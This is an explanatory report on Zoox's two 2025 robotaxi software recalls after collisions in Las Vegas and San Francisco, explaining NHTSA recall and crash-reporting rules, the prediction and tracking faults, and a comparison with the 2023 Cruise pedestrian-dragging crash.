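# The Zoox software recalls after the 2025 collisions in Las Vegas and San Francisco

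## Zoox's test fleet and how a software recall works

In the spring of 2025, two unoccupied driverless taxis from Zoox, a California company owned by Amazon, had minor collisions. On April 8, in Las Vegas, one collided with a passenger car after its software wrongly and overconfidently predicted where the car would go. On May 8, in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into another Zoox taxi that was standing still and fell right beside it. The taxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. After each collision, Zoox paused all driverless driving, changed its software and filed a safety recall covering 270 vehicles. In a safety recall, a manufacturer formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, of a safety defect and its remedy. Much of what the public knows about the two cases comes from Zoox's own filings, *Part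 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

### The fleet

Zoox was still testing at the time and had not opened its commercial ride service. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robotaxi crash in Las Vegas led to Zoox recall* (2025), the company started in Las Vegas in 2019 with Toyota Highlanders fitted with its own driving equipment, each with a safety driver. In 2024 it began testing its purpose-built robotaxi on selected roads there. The robotaxi is a four-person pod with sliding doors and no steering wheel or pedals. It can travel at up to 75 mph in either direction and senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, heat sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A Zoox spokeswoman told the newspaper that the April collision would not affect the public launch planned for later in 2025.

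The robotaxis stayed within geofences, the mapped areas where Zoox lets its driverless vehicles operate. Remote staff, whom Zoox calls its teleguidance team, could review a situation and guide a vehicle.

The Highlanders and the robotaxis ran the same driving software, so both recalls cover both kinds of vehicle. The figure of 270 therefore includes Highlanders as well as driverless taxis, and neither filing gives the number of each. Zoox put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100 percent each time, because a software fault is present in every copy of the release. In a recall of brake hoses or air bags, a bad batch may affect only a few cars in a hundred. The percentage doesn't measure how often a vehicle would meet the conditions that trigger the fault, and the Highlanders also had a person on board who could brake.

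### Four steps of driving

The legal name for such a system is an automated driving system, or ADS. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis. Engineers commonly divide driving into four steps.

When a man walks his dog along the sidewalk toward a crosswalk, the system first has to detect him. The software uses sensor data to classify him as a pedestrian and work out where he is. It then tracks him by keeping a continuous record of his position. If he passes behind a parked van for a second, a good tracking system keeps that record and recognizes him as the same person when he reappears. Next, the system predicts what he will do. He may step into the crosswalk or stop at the curb, and a sensible forecast gives some weight to each possibility. Last, the system plans the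 vehicle's path and speed. Here it would slow early enough to stop if he steps out.

Mistakes in one step affect the steps after it. A planner can avoid only what the earlier steps pass to it, so it can't avoid a person whom the system has stopped tracking. An overconfident forecast causes a different problem. If the system is almost certain that the man will cross, it may choose a path that works only if he does, and have no time left to correct when he stays put.

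The Las Vegas fault was in prediction, which led to a bad plan, while the San Francisco fault was in detection and tracking. Zoox's filings do not describe how its software divides these tasks, and real systems do not always separate them clearly, but the company uses the same terms. It described an "inaccurately confident prediction" in the Las Vegas case and "the loss of VRU tracking" in the San Francisco case. A VRU, or vulnerable road user, is a person outside a car, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider.

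### What counts as a safety defect, and who decides

The U.S. Code's definition of a defect is almost circular, since it includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The more decisive requirement is that the defect relate to motor vehicle safety, which the Code defines in terms of "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury in an accident.

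In a nonbinding enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it applies the terms "defect" and "unreasonable risk" to automated vehicles. The agency treats software as vehicle equipment. If the engineering cause of a problem is unknown, the agency asks whether the part has failed a significant number of times in normal use. If the cause is known, a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, the agency generally considers whether it is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. For a serious enough hazard, it accepts a very small number, a position it draws from a 1977 appeals court ruling on General Motors carburetors that could cause engine fires.

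On this reading, a single minor collision can be enough for a recall, as long as the company has found the cause and some harm is likely if it isn't fixed. Zoox told NHTSA in both cases that it had confirmed the root cause.

The manufacturer usually decides whether a defect requires a recall. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a company must notify the government once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. At Zoox, the Safety Committee made that decision. NHTSA can also require a recall against a company's wishes. It issues an initial decision, lets the manufacturer and other interested people present arguments, and, if it still finds a safety defect, orders the company to notify owners and provide a remedy. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption if it considers the defect inconsequential to safety.

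### The Part 573 report

The filing is named after Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of deciding that it is safety-related. Because the deadline is counted from that decision rather than from the crash, weeks can pass between a collision and a recall without the manufacturer missing it.

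The report must identify the affected vehicles or equipment and explain how the manufacturer determined which ones were affected. It must give their number and the estimated share with the defect, describe the defect and its risk, and give the remedy and the schedule for notifying owners and dealers. For a defect, it must also include a chronology of the main events behind the decision. The chronology is the most useful part for reconstructing a case, but it is also where the manufacturer has the most choice about what to include. Only a company reporting a breach of a federal safety standard has to supply the test results it considered, so Zoox could write that simulation had confirmed a finding without giving the simulation's results.

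NHTSA responds to a company's recall report with a letter. For the Las Vegas recall, this was *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), dated May 5. In it, NHTSA acknowledges the report, assigns the recall its public number, summarizes the problem and the remedy, and asks Zoox to check the details. NHTSA also reminds Zoox that it must send the agency copies of its recall notices, sell no vehicle with the defect until it has been fixed, and file eight quarterly progress reports. The letter does not assess whether Zoox had identified the right cause or whether the new software worked. Much of the text is standard, including instructions on whom owners should call, although Zoox was the only owner. The letter dates Zoox's report April 25, two days after the Safety Committee's last meeting on the subject, but the public copy of the report is dated May 1. The first date is within the deadline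 of five working days, and the second would be just outside it. The most likely explanation is that the public copy is a revised version, since Part 573 provides for later additions and corrections, but neither document explains the difference.

Zoox filed both recalls after installing the new software, which it could do across its own fleet within a day or two. With privately owned cars, the notice normally comes first, because owners have to learn of the problem before they can get it fixed. The rules require a report when a manufacturer finds a defect, whether or not the repair is complete. Part 573 also covers repairs made before the notice, since it requires a plan for reimbursing owners who have already paid for one. Even when the repair is done, the filing puts the fault on the public record, along with the software versions that contained it and the company's account of how it was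 discovered.

Under the statute, recall notices go to the vehicle's registered owners. Zoox stated that it "solely owns, operates, and directly controls" the equipment and the fleet and had never offered the equipment for sale, so there were no owners outside the company to notify.

### What "voluntary" means

Zoox described both filings as voluntary, which in ordinary recall language means that nobody ordered the recall. NHTSA uses the word this way in its recall brochure, which separates recalls that manufacturers initiate voluntarily from those influenced by NHTSA investigations. A manufacturer must still report a safety defect it has found, since the statute provides that it "shall notify" the government.

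Zoox could have made a narrower argument, that Part 573 did not cover its fleet. The rule applies to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and by Zoox's account its fleet never had. Read literally, that wording might exempt a company that only tests its own vehicles. But the statute's duty to notify has no such limit, and NHTSA includes makers of prototypes among the manufacturers it intends to check for compliance with the duty to recall unsafe vehicles. Zoox did not raise the argument in either filing, so it is unclear whether "voluntarily" was a legal position or just the customary phrase.

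A voluntary recall can still be made under pressure. In March 2025 Zoox filed an earlier recall, over unnecessarily hard braking, after telling NHTSA for months that in its preliminary view there was no defect. According to Zoox's *Chronology*, the company filed "in light of NHTSA's position". Zoox called that filing voluntary too.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Unlike a recall, a crash report doesn't depend on anyone deciding that there is a defect, and it reaches NHTSA sooner. Since 2021, the agency has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The second amended version was in force from May 15, 2023 until June 16, 2025, so it applied to both Zoox collisions.

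It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A vehicle also counts as involved if it contributed to somebody else's impact, for instance by braking. The crash is reportable if the driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. The company's reporting deadline depends on the outcome and who was involved.

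| Crash on a public road with the ADS on | Report due after the company has notice |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user | Within 1 day, with an update on the 10th day |
| None of the above, but a vehicle needs towing or an air bag deploys | Within 5 days |
| Any other crash | By the 15th of the following month |

The order defines a vulnerable road user as anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. Even a slight injury to such a person triggers the one-day deadline, regardless of who hit whom, so the San Francisco collision belongs in the table's top row. The order also defines "notice" broadly, so a news story or a customer's complaint can start the reporting period even if the company hasn't verified it.

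NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) later extended the one-day deadline to five days and let companies leave out many less serious crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less.

The companies write these reports themselves. NHTSA publishes them as submitted, apart from redactions and a few fields that it generates. Its guide to the data, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), warns that they "may be incomplete or unverified". A company with one day to file, for example, may not yet know whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company must send an update when it receives new information but has no duty to look for more. The company may also ask the agency to keep the software version and the written narrative confidential. Because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they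 run or how far they drive, the crash counts alone cannot show whether one fleet is safer than another.

There are still reasons to give the reports some weight. A robotaxi records its own movements in detail, so its operator can usually reconstruct a collision more fully than a human driver could. The operator could also face a civil penalty of up to $26,315 per violation per day under the second amended order if a report is late, incomplete or untruthful. But the operator chooses which details go into the narrative, and the other driver or the scooter rider has no part in writing it.

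## The Las Vegas collision of 8 April 2025 and the first recall

The collision happened at 4:24 on a clear Tuesday afternoon. The fullest account is the crash report Zoox sent to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10473* (2025), a page on a website that tracks robotaxis, reproduces the version Zoox updated in June 2025.

### The crash

An empty robotaxi was driving east in the right lane of a street whose name NHTSA has redacted. A passenger car began what looked like a left turn across the eastbound lanes in front of it to head west. According to Goytia (2025), in *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash*, the car was coming out of a commercial driveway. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed the robotaxi and steered right. But the car stopped abruptly in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi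 pass. The robotaxi braked hard, but its front bumper and wheel struck the left side of the car's front end.

If the car had kept turning left out of the driveway on the right side of the road, the robotaxi could have steered right and passed behind it. But the car stopped short and was still in that space. The crash report lists the robotaxi's movement before the collision as "Lane / Road Departure", which NHTSA defines as leaving the original lane of travel. The robotaxi had apparently left its lane to go around a car that, by Zoox's account, stayed in the shoulder lane. It is unclear whether the robotaxi would have passed safely if it had driven straight on.

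Both vehicles had minor damage. The robotaxi's fender and suspension were damaged, and a tow truck took it away for inspection. The car's driver reversed off the road and stayed to exchange information with Zoox's staff. Zoox's remote team notified the police, who did not send anyone, and the police later told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that there was no incident report. Zoox nonetheless named the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department on its form as the investigating agency. Zoox also reported that the robotaxi was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which Zoox designed it to drive.

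The form gives the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph. This is almost certainly the speed at or just before contact, because Zoox attributed the crash to a fault that occurs only above 40 mph. NHTSA defines the field, "Precrash Speed", as the speed "at the time of the incident", but the name suggests the speed before any braking, and Zoox may not have read it the same way every time. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-11096*, on a June 2025 crash, the figure is 1 mph for a robotaxi that had braked to a near stop when an SUV hit it from behind, which has to be the speed at or near contact. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10055*, on a February 2025 crash, it is 40 mph for a Highlander that had braked hard before the collision, which looks more like the speed before braking.

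### The overconfident prediction

In recall 25E-029, Zoox said the defect could arise when a Zoox vehicle is travelling at more than 40 mph and another vehicle "incrementally encroaches" on its lane from a perpendicular driveway, then stops. Before that vehicle stops, the Zoox software may predict with too much confidence that the other vehicle will continue into the lane. The software may then plan a path based on that prediction, leaving the Zoox vehicle unable to respond in time.

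A forecast can turn out wrong without being overconfident. Nobody can know whether a driver edging out of a driveway will go or wait, so even a good forecast will sometimes favor the wrong outcome. Forecasts are well calibrated if outcomes rated 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time. An overconfident forecast gives too little weight to the alternative, which can change what the planner does even when the most likely outcome stays the same.

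An invented example shows how, since Zoox has published no probabilities or penalties of this kind. Suppose the planner can either steer behind the car or brake hard at once. Steering has no penalty if the car keeps going but causes a collision if it stops, while braking avoids a collision either way. Suppose also that the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 10 for hard braking. Hard braking is penalized because it is unpleasant for riders and a driver behind may not stop in time. Unnecessary hard braking was the subject of Zoox's March 2025 recall.

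The expected cost of steering is the probability that the car stops, multiplied by 100:

- If the software is 95 percent sure that the car will keep going, steering has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5. That is less than 10, so the planner steers.
- If the software is 60 percent sure, steering has an expected cost of 0.40 × 100 = 40. That is more than 10, so the planner brakes.

With these penalties, the planner switches from braking to steering at 90 percent. The same outcome is more likely in both forecasts, but the planner relies on it only when the forecast is 95 percent. Suppose that drivers actually keep going only 60 percent of the time, while the software forecasts 95 percent. The planner will steer every time and collide in four encounters out of ten, even though steering is the correct choice for that forecast.

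Real driving software has more than two options and updates its forecasts continually. It can slow down moderately until the car's path is clearer, and its confidence should fall once the car begins to stop. An overconfident forecast delays hard braking because the vehicle commits to a path too early. The crash report fits this pattern, since the robotaxi first slowed and steered, and braked hard only after the car had stopped.

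Engineers can fix such a fault in at least two ways. They can calibrate the forecast better, or they can make the planner leave the vehicle room to avoid a collision even when the forecast is confident. Zoox described its remedy only as "a software update to address the issues identified above", so outsiders cannot tell which it chose, or whether it did both. Its entry for the cause repeats that the vehicle may make an inaccurately confident prediction above 40 mph but does not explain why.

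### Why speed mattered

A late decision matters more at higher speed. A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold plus the distance it needs to brake:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of half a second and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). These numbers are also illustrative, since the filing gives neither.

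| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 6.7 m | 12.8 m | 19.5 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 10.1 m | 28.9 m | 39.0 m |

The vehicle at 45 mph is going 50% faster than the one at 30 mph but needs twice the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If both start to react at the same point, the faster vehicle is still going about 37 mph where the slower one stops.

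The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how close the robotaxi came to stopping in time. If it hit the car at 11 mph while braking at 7 m/s², it needed another 1.7 metres to stop. A vehicle travelling at 40 mph covers that distance in about a tenth of a second. The robotaxi had already slowed somewhat before it braked hard, so it would have had to brake slightly more than a tenth of a second earlier, but on these assumptions a few tenths would have been more than enough.

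Stopping distance rises smoothly with speed, so the 40 mph threshold must come from Zoox's own findings. Zoox wrote that it had "confirmed, with simulation and analysis" that the condition would occur only above that speed. The filing is compatible with two explanations. The software may have made the bad forecast only at higher speeds, or it may have made equally overconfident forecasts at 30 mph but had enough room to recover. The second explanation would mean the forecasts also had a weakness at lower speeds, even if it caused no collisions in the simulations.

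### The pause and the repair

Zoox stopped driverless driving in every geofence on the day of the crash. On April 10 it reopened the geofences with maximum speeds below 40 mph but kept the Las Vegas routes above 40 mph closed.

Zoox did not name the areas that reopened, but the speed limits in a later letter give some idea. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) allowed Zoox to demonstrate its robotaxis on roads with posted limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, California, where Zoox has its headquarters, and 45 mph in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. If the limits were similar in April, those in San Francisco were well below the threshold, the highest in Foster City was at it, and those on some Las Vegas roads were above it.

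This partial reopening came a day before Zoox confirmed the root cause, so the company was relying on simulation to show where the problem could occur. Lower speeds leave more room to stop, which makes the decision easier to defend. But its soundness still depended on whether Zoox had simulated the right situations, and the company has not published the results.

On April 11, Zoox confirmed the cause, implemented an update and began testing it in simulation and on retrofitted test vehicles with drivers on board. It reported the crash to NHTSA on April 13, the last of the five days that the Standing General Order allows when a vehicle needs towing. The update passed Zoox's safety clearance process on April 15. Zoox did not say how many simulated encounters or test miles this process involved, or what standard the update had to meet.

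Zoox installed the new software on April 16 and 17 and, after confirming the installation, resumed driverless operations in all geofences on April 17. The slower areas had been closed for two days and the faster Las Vegas routes for nine, a pause that David Shepardson of Reuters reported as "several days". The affected releases, beginning with version 24.32, had been on public roads since August 1, 2024, more than eight months before the crash exposed the fault.

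### The filing date and the announcement

Zoox's Safety Committee met on April 17 and April 23 and decided to file a recall. NHTSA's letter gives the filing date as April 25, but the posted copy of the report is dated May 1. Zoox most likely filed on April 25 and submitted a revised version on May 1, since the paperwork for a later recall, over software that could fail to respond to heavy smoke, shows the same pattern. Zoox submitted its first report for that recall on July 8, 2026 (Zoox, 2026) and a revised version, carrying the new date, on July 16 (Zoox, 2026). NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), keeps July 8 as the date of the manufacturer's report.

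If the same practice applied a year earlier, Zoox filed the Las Vegas recall on April 25, 2025, and submitted the posted version on May 1. No public explanation exists of what Zoox changed between those dates.

Zoox publicly announced the recall on Tuesday, May 6, in a post on its website. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision* (2025), the Review-Journal and Reuters all date the announcement to Tuesday. Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* dates it to Monday, which appears to be a mistake.

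Zoox announced the recall four weeks after the crash and nearly three weeks after the repair. The crash report became public nine days later, on May 15, when NHTSA released the monthly batch that included reports received in the first half of April.

### Where the accounts differ

Zoox's public statement and its crash report share several phrases, and most news stories repeated the statement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some details also differ, even among Zoox's own accounts.

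One difference between the accounts is how the other car moved. In its statement, quoted at length in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), Zoox described a car "quickly approaching the lane" in which the robotaxi was traveling. In the recall report, Zoox described vehicles that encroach incrementally, especially those that "creep forward, but stop eventually". NHTSA summarized the defect as involving a vehicle that "slowly approaches perpendicularly and stops". Fox Business printed both the quick and the slow approach in the same article without commenting on the difference.

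Both descriptions might be accurate. The car could have crept forward, sped up and then stopped, which would fit the "abrupt stop" in the crash report. Or the recall may describe a wider group of situations that Zoox found in simulation, of which this crash was an untypical example. The difference matters for judging the software, because there is much less reason to expect a car to continue if it inches toward the road than if it darts, since drivers often inch forward to get a better view before deciding whether to go. The recall report is the better guide to the defect, because a manufacturer has a legal duty to describe it there. But it does not give this car's speed, and Zoox has not released measurements that would settle the question.

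Zoox also wrote, in both the statement and the crash report, that contact was "unavoidable". This may well be true of the last moment, when the car had stopped and the robotaxi was already braking hard. But if the recall is right, the collision could have been avoided earlier, because the defect Zoox reported is a forecast that can leave the vehicle too little time to avoid a collision.

The accounts of injuries changed over time. The recall report reads "There were no injuries", but Zoox wrote more cautiously in its public statement that no injuries "were reported". In June 2025, Zoox updated the crash report because the other driver had made an injury claim. According to Platform Aeronaut, the claim alleged "neck pain, middle and lower back pain, and left wrist pain", which Zoox called non-specific. The report includes no medical finding and does not indicate whether the driver saw a doctor.

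The news stories from May could not have included this claim. The updated report's injury field still reads "No Injuries Reported", although NHTSA defines that entry to mean that no injuries were reported or alleged. Even a possible injury that needed no treatment belongs in the "Minor" category. The field therefore contradicts the report's own narrative, and a researcher who counted injuries from the field alone would record none for this crash.

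The press also often misdescribed the 270 recalled vehicles. Engadget called them robotaxis in its headline, while Shepardson and Fox Business called them driverless vehicles. Goytia correctly reported that the figure also included the retrofitted Highlanders. NHTSA's letter may have added to the confusion. NHTSA listed the recalled products as the robotaxi, which it called the "Zoox Sedan", and the driving system. It wrote that Zoox had repaired all affected "driverless fleet vehicles" and did not mention the Highlanders.

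The number of robotaxis among the 270 is still not public. The August 2025 letter had an appendix listing the robotaxis that Zoox wanted to demonstrate, but NHTSA withheld the appendix at Zoox's request. The letter initially limited Zoox to operating 50 of them at a time. The limit would have had little purpose unless Zoox had listed more than 50, or expected to, but the number on the road in April cannot be inferred from it.

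## The San Francisco scooter collision of 8 May 2025 and the second recall

An e-scooter rider ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi at a San Francisco intersection at 7:53 on a clear Thursday evening, exactly three weeks after the company had reopened all its geofences. The fullest account is again Zoox's crash report to NHTSA. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10711* (2025) reproduces the updated version.

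### The collision and what the robotaxi did next

The robotaxi was heading south and slowing for a right turn. The rider was also heading south, in the curb lane, apparently to the robotaxi's right. As the rider began to enter the intersection, the robotaxi braked to a stop. The rider hit its right rear side and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move, completed the turn and stopped a short distance down the other street. It did not touch the rider again.

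The rider got up and walked the scooter to the sidewalk, where a member of Zoox's operations team was waiting. The rider reported a "chipped tooth and jaw pain", declined medical attention, exchanged information and rode away on the scooter. The published text has a redaction directly before "chipped tooth", so the rider may have said more. Zoox classified the injury as "Minor" and attributed it to the initial collision. The robotaxi was not damaged. Nobody called the police, so there is no police report to compare with Zoox's account. The California DMV (2026), which oversees autonomous vehicle testing in the state, lists a separate collision report filed by Zoox.

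News stories and the crash report differ on who was turning and why the robotaxi stopped. Shepardson and Singh (2025) of Reuters wrote that the scooter rider was turning at low speed, but according to the crash report, the robotaxi was turning. Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis* states that the robotaxi was yielding to other motorists. The crash report links the stop to the rider's arrival at the intersection, which suggests that the robotaxi was yielding to the rider.

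The robotaxi had probably begun its turn by then, since Zoox listed its movement as "Making Right Turn". A vehicle that stops partway through a right turn can block the path of someone coming up along the curb. It is unclear whether this one did, because Zoox has not published the robotaxi's angle or how much room the rider had to stop.

The recall concerns the robotaxi's departure with a person on the ground beside it. Zoox did not describe the stop or the collision as the result of a defect. In the recall report's chronology, Zoox wrote only that the robotaxi "started to move". The crash report is the better source on this movement because it shows that the robotaxi drove through the rest of the turn.

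### How the software could lose a person

In recall 25E037, Zoox described a problem that can occur when a vehicle is stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1.1 mph). If a vulnerable road user is lying at certain places immediately beside it, the vehicle may, "under certain rare scenarios", drive off without continuing to detect that person.

The San Francisco failure was one of detection and tracking, and the question was whether the software still had a record of the rider. In Las Vegas, the software had detected the car but predicted its path with too much confidence.

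Early coverage blurred the difference between the San Francisco and Las Vegas defects. In *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, Knobloch wrote that the new case appeared to involve a problem similar to the one in Las Vegas. NHTSA may have encouraged this reading with a statement, quoted in NBC Miami's *Amazon's Zoox robotaxi unit issues second software recall in a month*, warning that drivers may wrongly predict the path of a cyclist or scooter rider. That warning is somewhat relevant to the collision but unrelated to the defect. NHTSA's later summary, in Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software may fail to detect a person* (2025), correctly describes a vehicle that may move after failing to detect someone right next to it.

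Zoox's wording leaves unclear how the software failed. Its description of the defect refers to a loss of tracking, which implies that the software had detected the person and then lost them. For the cause, Zoox writes only that the vehicle "may not detect" someone lying in certain places. Both could be true of the same event if the software tracked the rider while they were upright but failed to detect them on the ground.

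Zoox has not explained why those places were a problem. Parts of the vehicle may have blocked its sensors' view of the ground close by, or the software may have learned to recognize people mainly from examples of them standing, walking or riding.

Tracking a person is harder when the sensors' view is blocked. Suppose that sensors with a clear view of a person miss them in one update out of ten, and that the misses are independent. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so after ten misses the software can safely conclude that the person has left. But if the vehicle's body hides the person, every update will be a miss whether or not someone is there, so no number of misses is evidence that the space is empty. A rule that deletes a record after a fixed number of misses works well for people in plain view, but it could delete the record of someone lying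 in a blind spot.

The obvious remedy is to keep the record until the sensors can confirm that the space is clear. False or outdated records would then leave robotaxis stopped in traffic with nobody near them, but a needless wait is much less serious than driving off too soon when a person has just fallen beside the vehicle.

### Whether higher speeds were safe

Zoox told NHTSA that the risk "does not occur at higher speeds", partly because a moving vehicle is highly unlikely to lose track of a person. This is plausible because, as a vehicle moves, its sensors scan the same patch of road from changing angles, and it soon leaves behind anyone lying beside it. But Zoox gave no figure for "highly unlikely". The relevant rate is the one for people who have just fallen or been in a collision, whose movements and posture are unusual, rather than the rate in ordinary driving.

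A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows that a robotaxi travelling at speed can lose track of a person knocked into its path. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a robotaxi in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the Cruise software lost track of her two seconds before the robotaxi hit her, while travelling at almost 18 mph. The software recognized her intermittently until 0.3 seconds before impact but never tracked her steadily again. The robotaxi braked because it detected an unidentified object ahead. Cruise used different software, so the crash does not disprove Zoox's claim about its own, but it shows why that claim needs evidence from collisions and falls.

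Zoox also argued that a separate system, running in parallel, detects impacts and notifies the teleguidance team for "closer review". This would help only if the person fell because of an impact with the Zoox vehicle. Someone who tripped beside it or was knocked down by another car might not trigger the system.

For a notification to protect anyone, the vehicle must also wait for a reply. The Cruise robotaxi sent its remote staff an automatic request for guidance after the collision, but it began to move again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. By the time the staff connected, it was already pulling over with the woman underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argued that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian could have prevented the dragging entirely. Zoox did not say whether its vehicles have to wait for a reply.

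The May 8 collision is the biggest difficulty for this argument. A scooter had just hit the robotaxi, which is the kind of event an impact detector is meant to catch, but the robotaxi still drove off. The impact may have been too light to register, or the system may not have worked in a stationary vehicle. The system may also have alerted the teleguidance team without holding the robotaxi in place, or a team member may have let it continue. Zoox's recall report does not specify which of these happened, or whether the system responded. A Zoox employee met the rider on the sidewalk, but the crash report does not state how the employee learned of the collision.

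If the system failed to respond to a real impact at a standstill, Zoox would need to show that it works better at speed. It may well, since a harder impact is easier to detect, but the filing gives no results that would let an outsider judge. An injury could also occur at well above 0.5 m/s, because that threshold applies when the software loses track of the person, and a vehicle that has set off can be going considerably faster when it reaches them.

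### The pause and the update

The dates in Zoox's chronology overlap, because the company was testing the repair while it answered NHTSA's questions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | Zoox stops driverless operations in all geofences |
| May 9 | Zoox reports the crash to NHTSA and offers the agency a call about it |
| May 8–15 | Zoox confirms the root cause, implements an update and tests it in simulation and on both kinds of vehicle |
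| May 13–21 | Zoox meets NHTSA several times and answers further questions |
| May 15–20 | The update goes through Zoox's safety clearance process |
| May 19 and 21 | The Safety Committee meets and decides to file a recall |
| May 21 | Zoox installs the update and resumes operations in all geofences |
| May 22 | Zoox files the recall |

Zoox reported the crash to NHTSA within the one-day deadline for crashes involving a vulnerable road user. Driverless operations stopped for 13 days, with no partial reopening like the one in April. Zoox did not explain the difference, but the type of fault is a likely reason. In April, the company could avoid the conditions known to cause the problem by keeping its robotaxis below 40 mph. The May fault involved setting off after a stop, which every robotaxi has to do, so no speed limit or choice of route would have avoided it.

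Some Zoox vehicles stayed on the road during the pause. The California DMV lists two Zoox collisions on May 10 and another on May 13, most likely involving the retrofitted Highlanders with safety drivers. Zoox said all vehicles on public roads had new software "as of May 21", so some Highlanders may have driven with the faulty version until then.

The recalled software was on public roads from August 1, 2024 to May 7, 2025. This includes the release that Zoox installed in mid-April to correct the Las Vegas fault, so that release passed the company's safety clearance with the tracking fault still in it. This is not surprising if Zoox had concentrated on the behavior it had just changed, but it means the public can learn less from a successful clearance about the rest of the software.

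In the recall report, Zoox described the remedy as a software update "to address the issue identified above". In a public statement quoted in TechCrunch's *Zoox issues second robotaxi software recall in a month following collision*, Zoox said the update would "improve perception tracking" and do more to keep the vehicle from moving while someone might be close beside it. The second change seems to be a stricter rule about when the vehicle may set off. It could be the more valuable of the two if it works when tracking fails, for instance by holding the vehicle after any possible contact. If it relies on the same record of where people are, it would fail along with the tracking.

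Zoox did not say which it was, where the blind spots were, how often the fault had appeared in simulation or what result the update had to achieve. The company said it had shared information and video with regulators, so NHTSA may know much more, but the video is not public.

### The comparison with Cruise

Several news stories compared the collision with the Cruise crash. In both cases, a stationary robotaxi started moving just after a collision because its software did not recognize that a person was on the ground. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a fault that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "low on the ground" in the vehicle's path. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have kept the vehicle where it was. Zoox has not reported any such maneuver, and its robotaxi appears to have resumed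 its turn.

The harm was far greater in the Cruise case. The Cruise robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. The scooter rider walked away, and Zoox reported no contact after the fall. But Zoox has not said how closely its robotaxi passed the rider. If the software had lost track of the rider, it could not have been steering around them on purpose, and the robotaxi may have avoided a second impact by luck.

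The companies also responded differently. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks. California suspended its permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Its recall, filed on November 2, covered 950 vehicles. That filing was in some ways more informative than Zoox's. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said the updated software would have kept the vehicle stationary on October 2. Zoox did not estimate how often a collision could recur or say how its updated robotaxi would have behaved on May 8.

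Zoox was more open about the crash itself. Its updated report describes how the robotaxi moved off after the rider fell. Zoox wrote that it submitted the update to correct the location field, which implies that the original report also described the movement. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging, although Cruise had given NHTSA a video that showed it. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer oversight. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise would pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

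By then Cruise had lost its chief executive and cut 24 percent of its workforce. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the considerable time and resources the work would need. GM's stated reasons were commercial, and the decision came 14 months after the crash, so it is hard to know how much the crash contributed to the closure and how much the cost of the business did.

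## How the two recalls compare with Zoox's others

Zoox had filed one recall before the Las Vegas crash, and it filed two more after the San Francisco collision. *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls*, a web page that republishes NHTSA data, listed five recalls in August 2026. It gives a total of 1,235 affected vehicles, but that figure counts much of the fleet several times.

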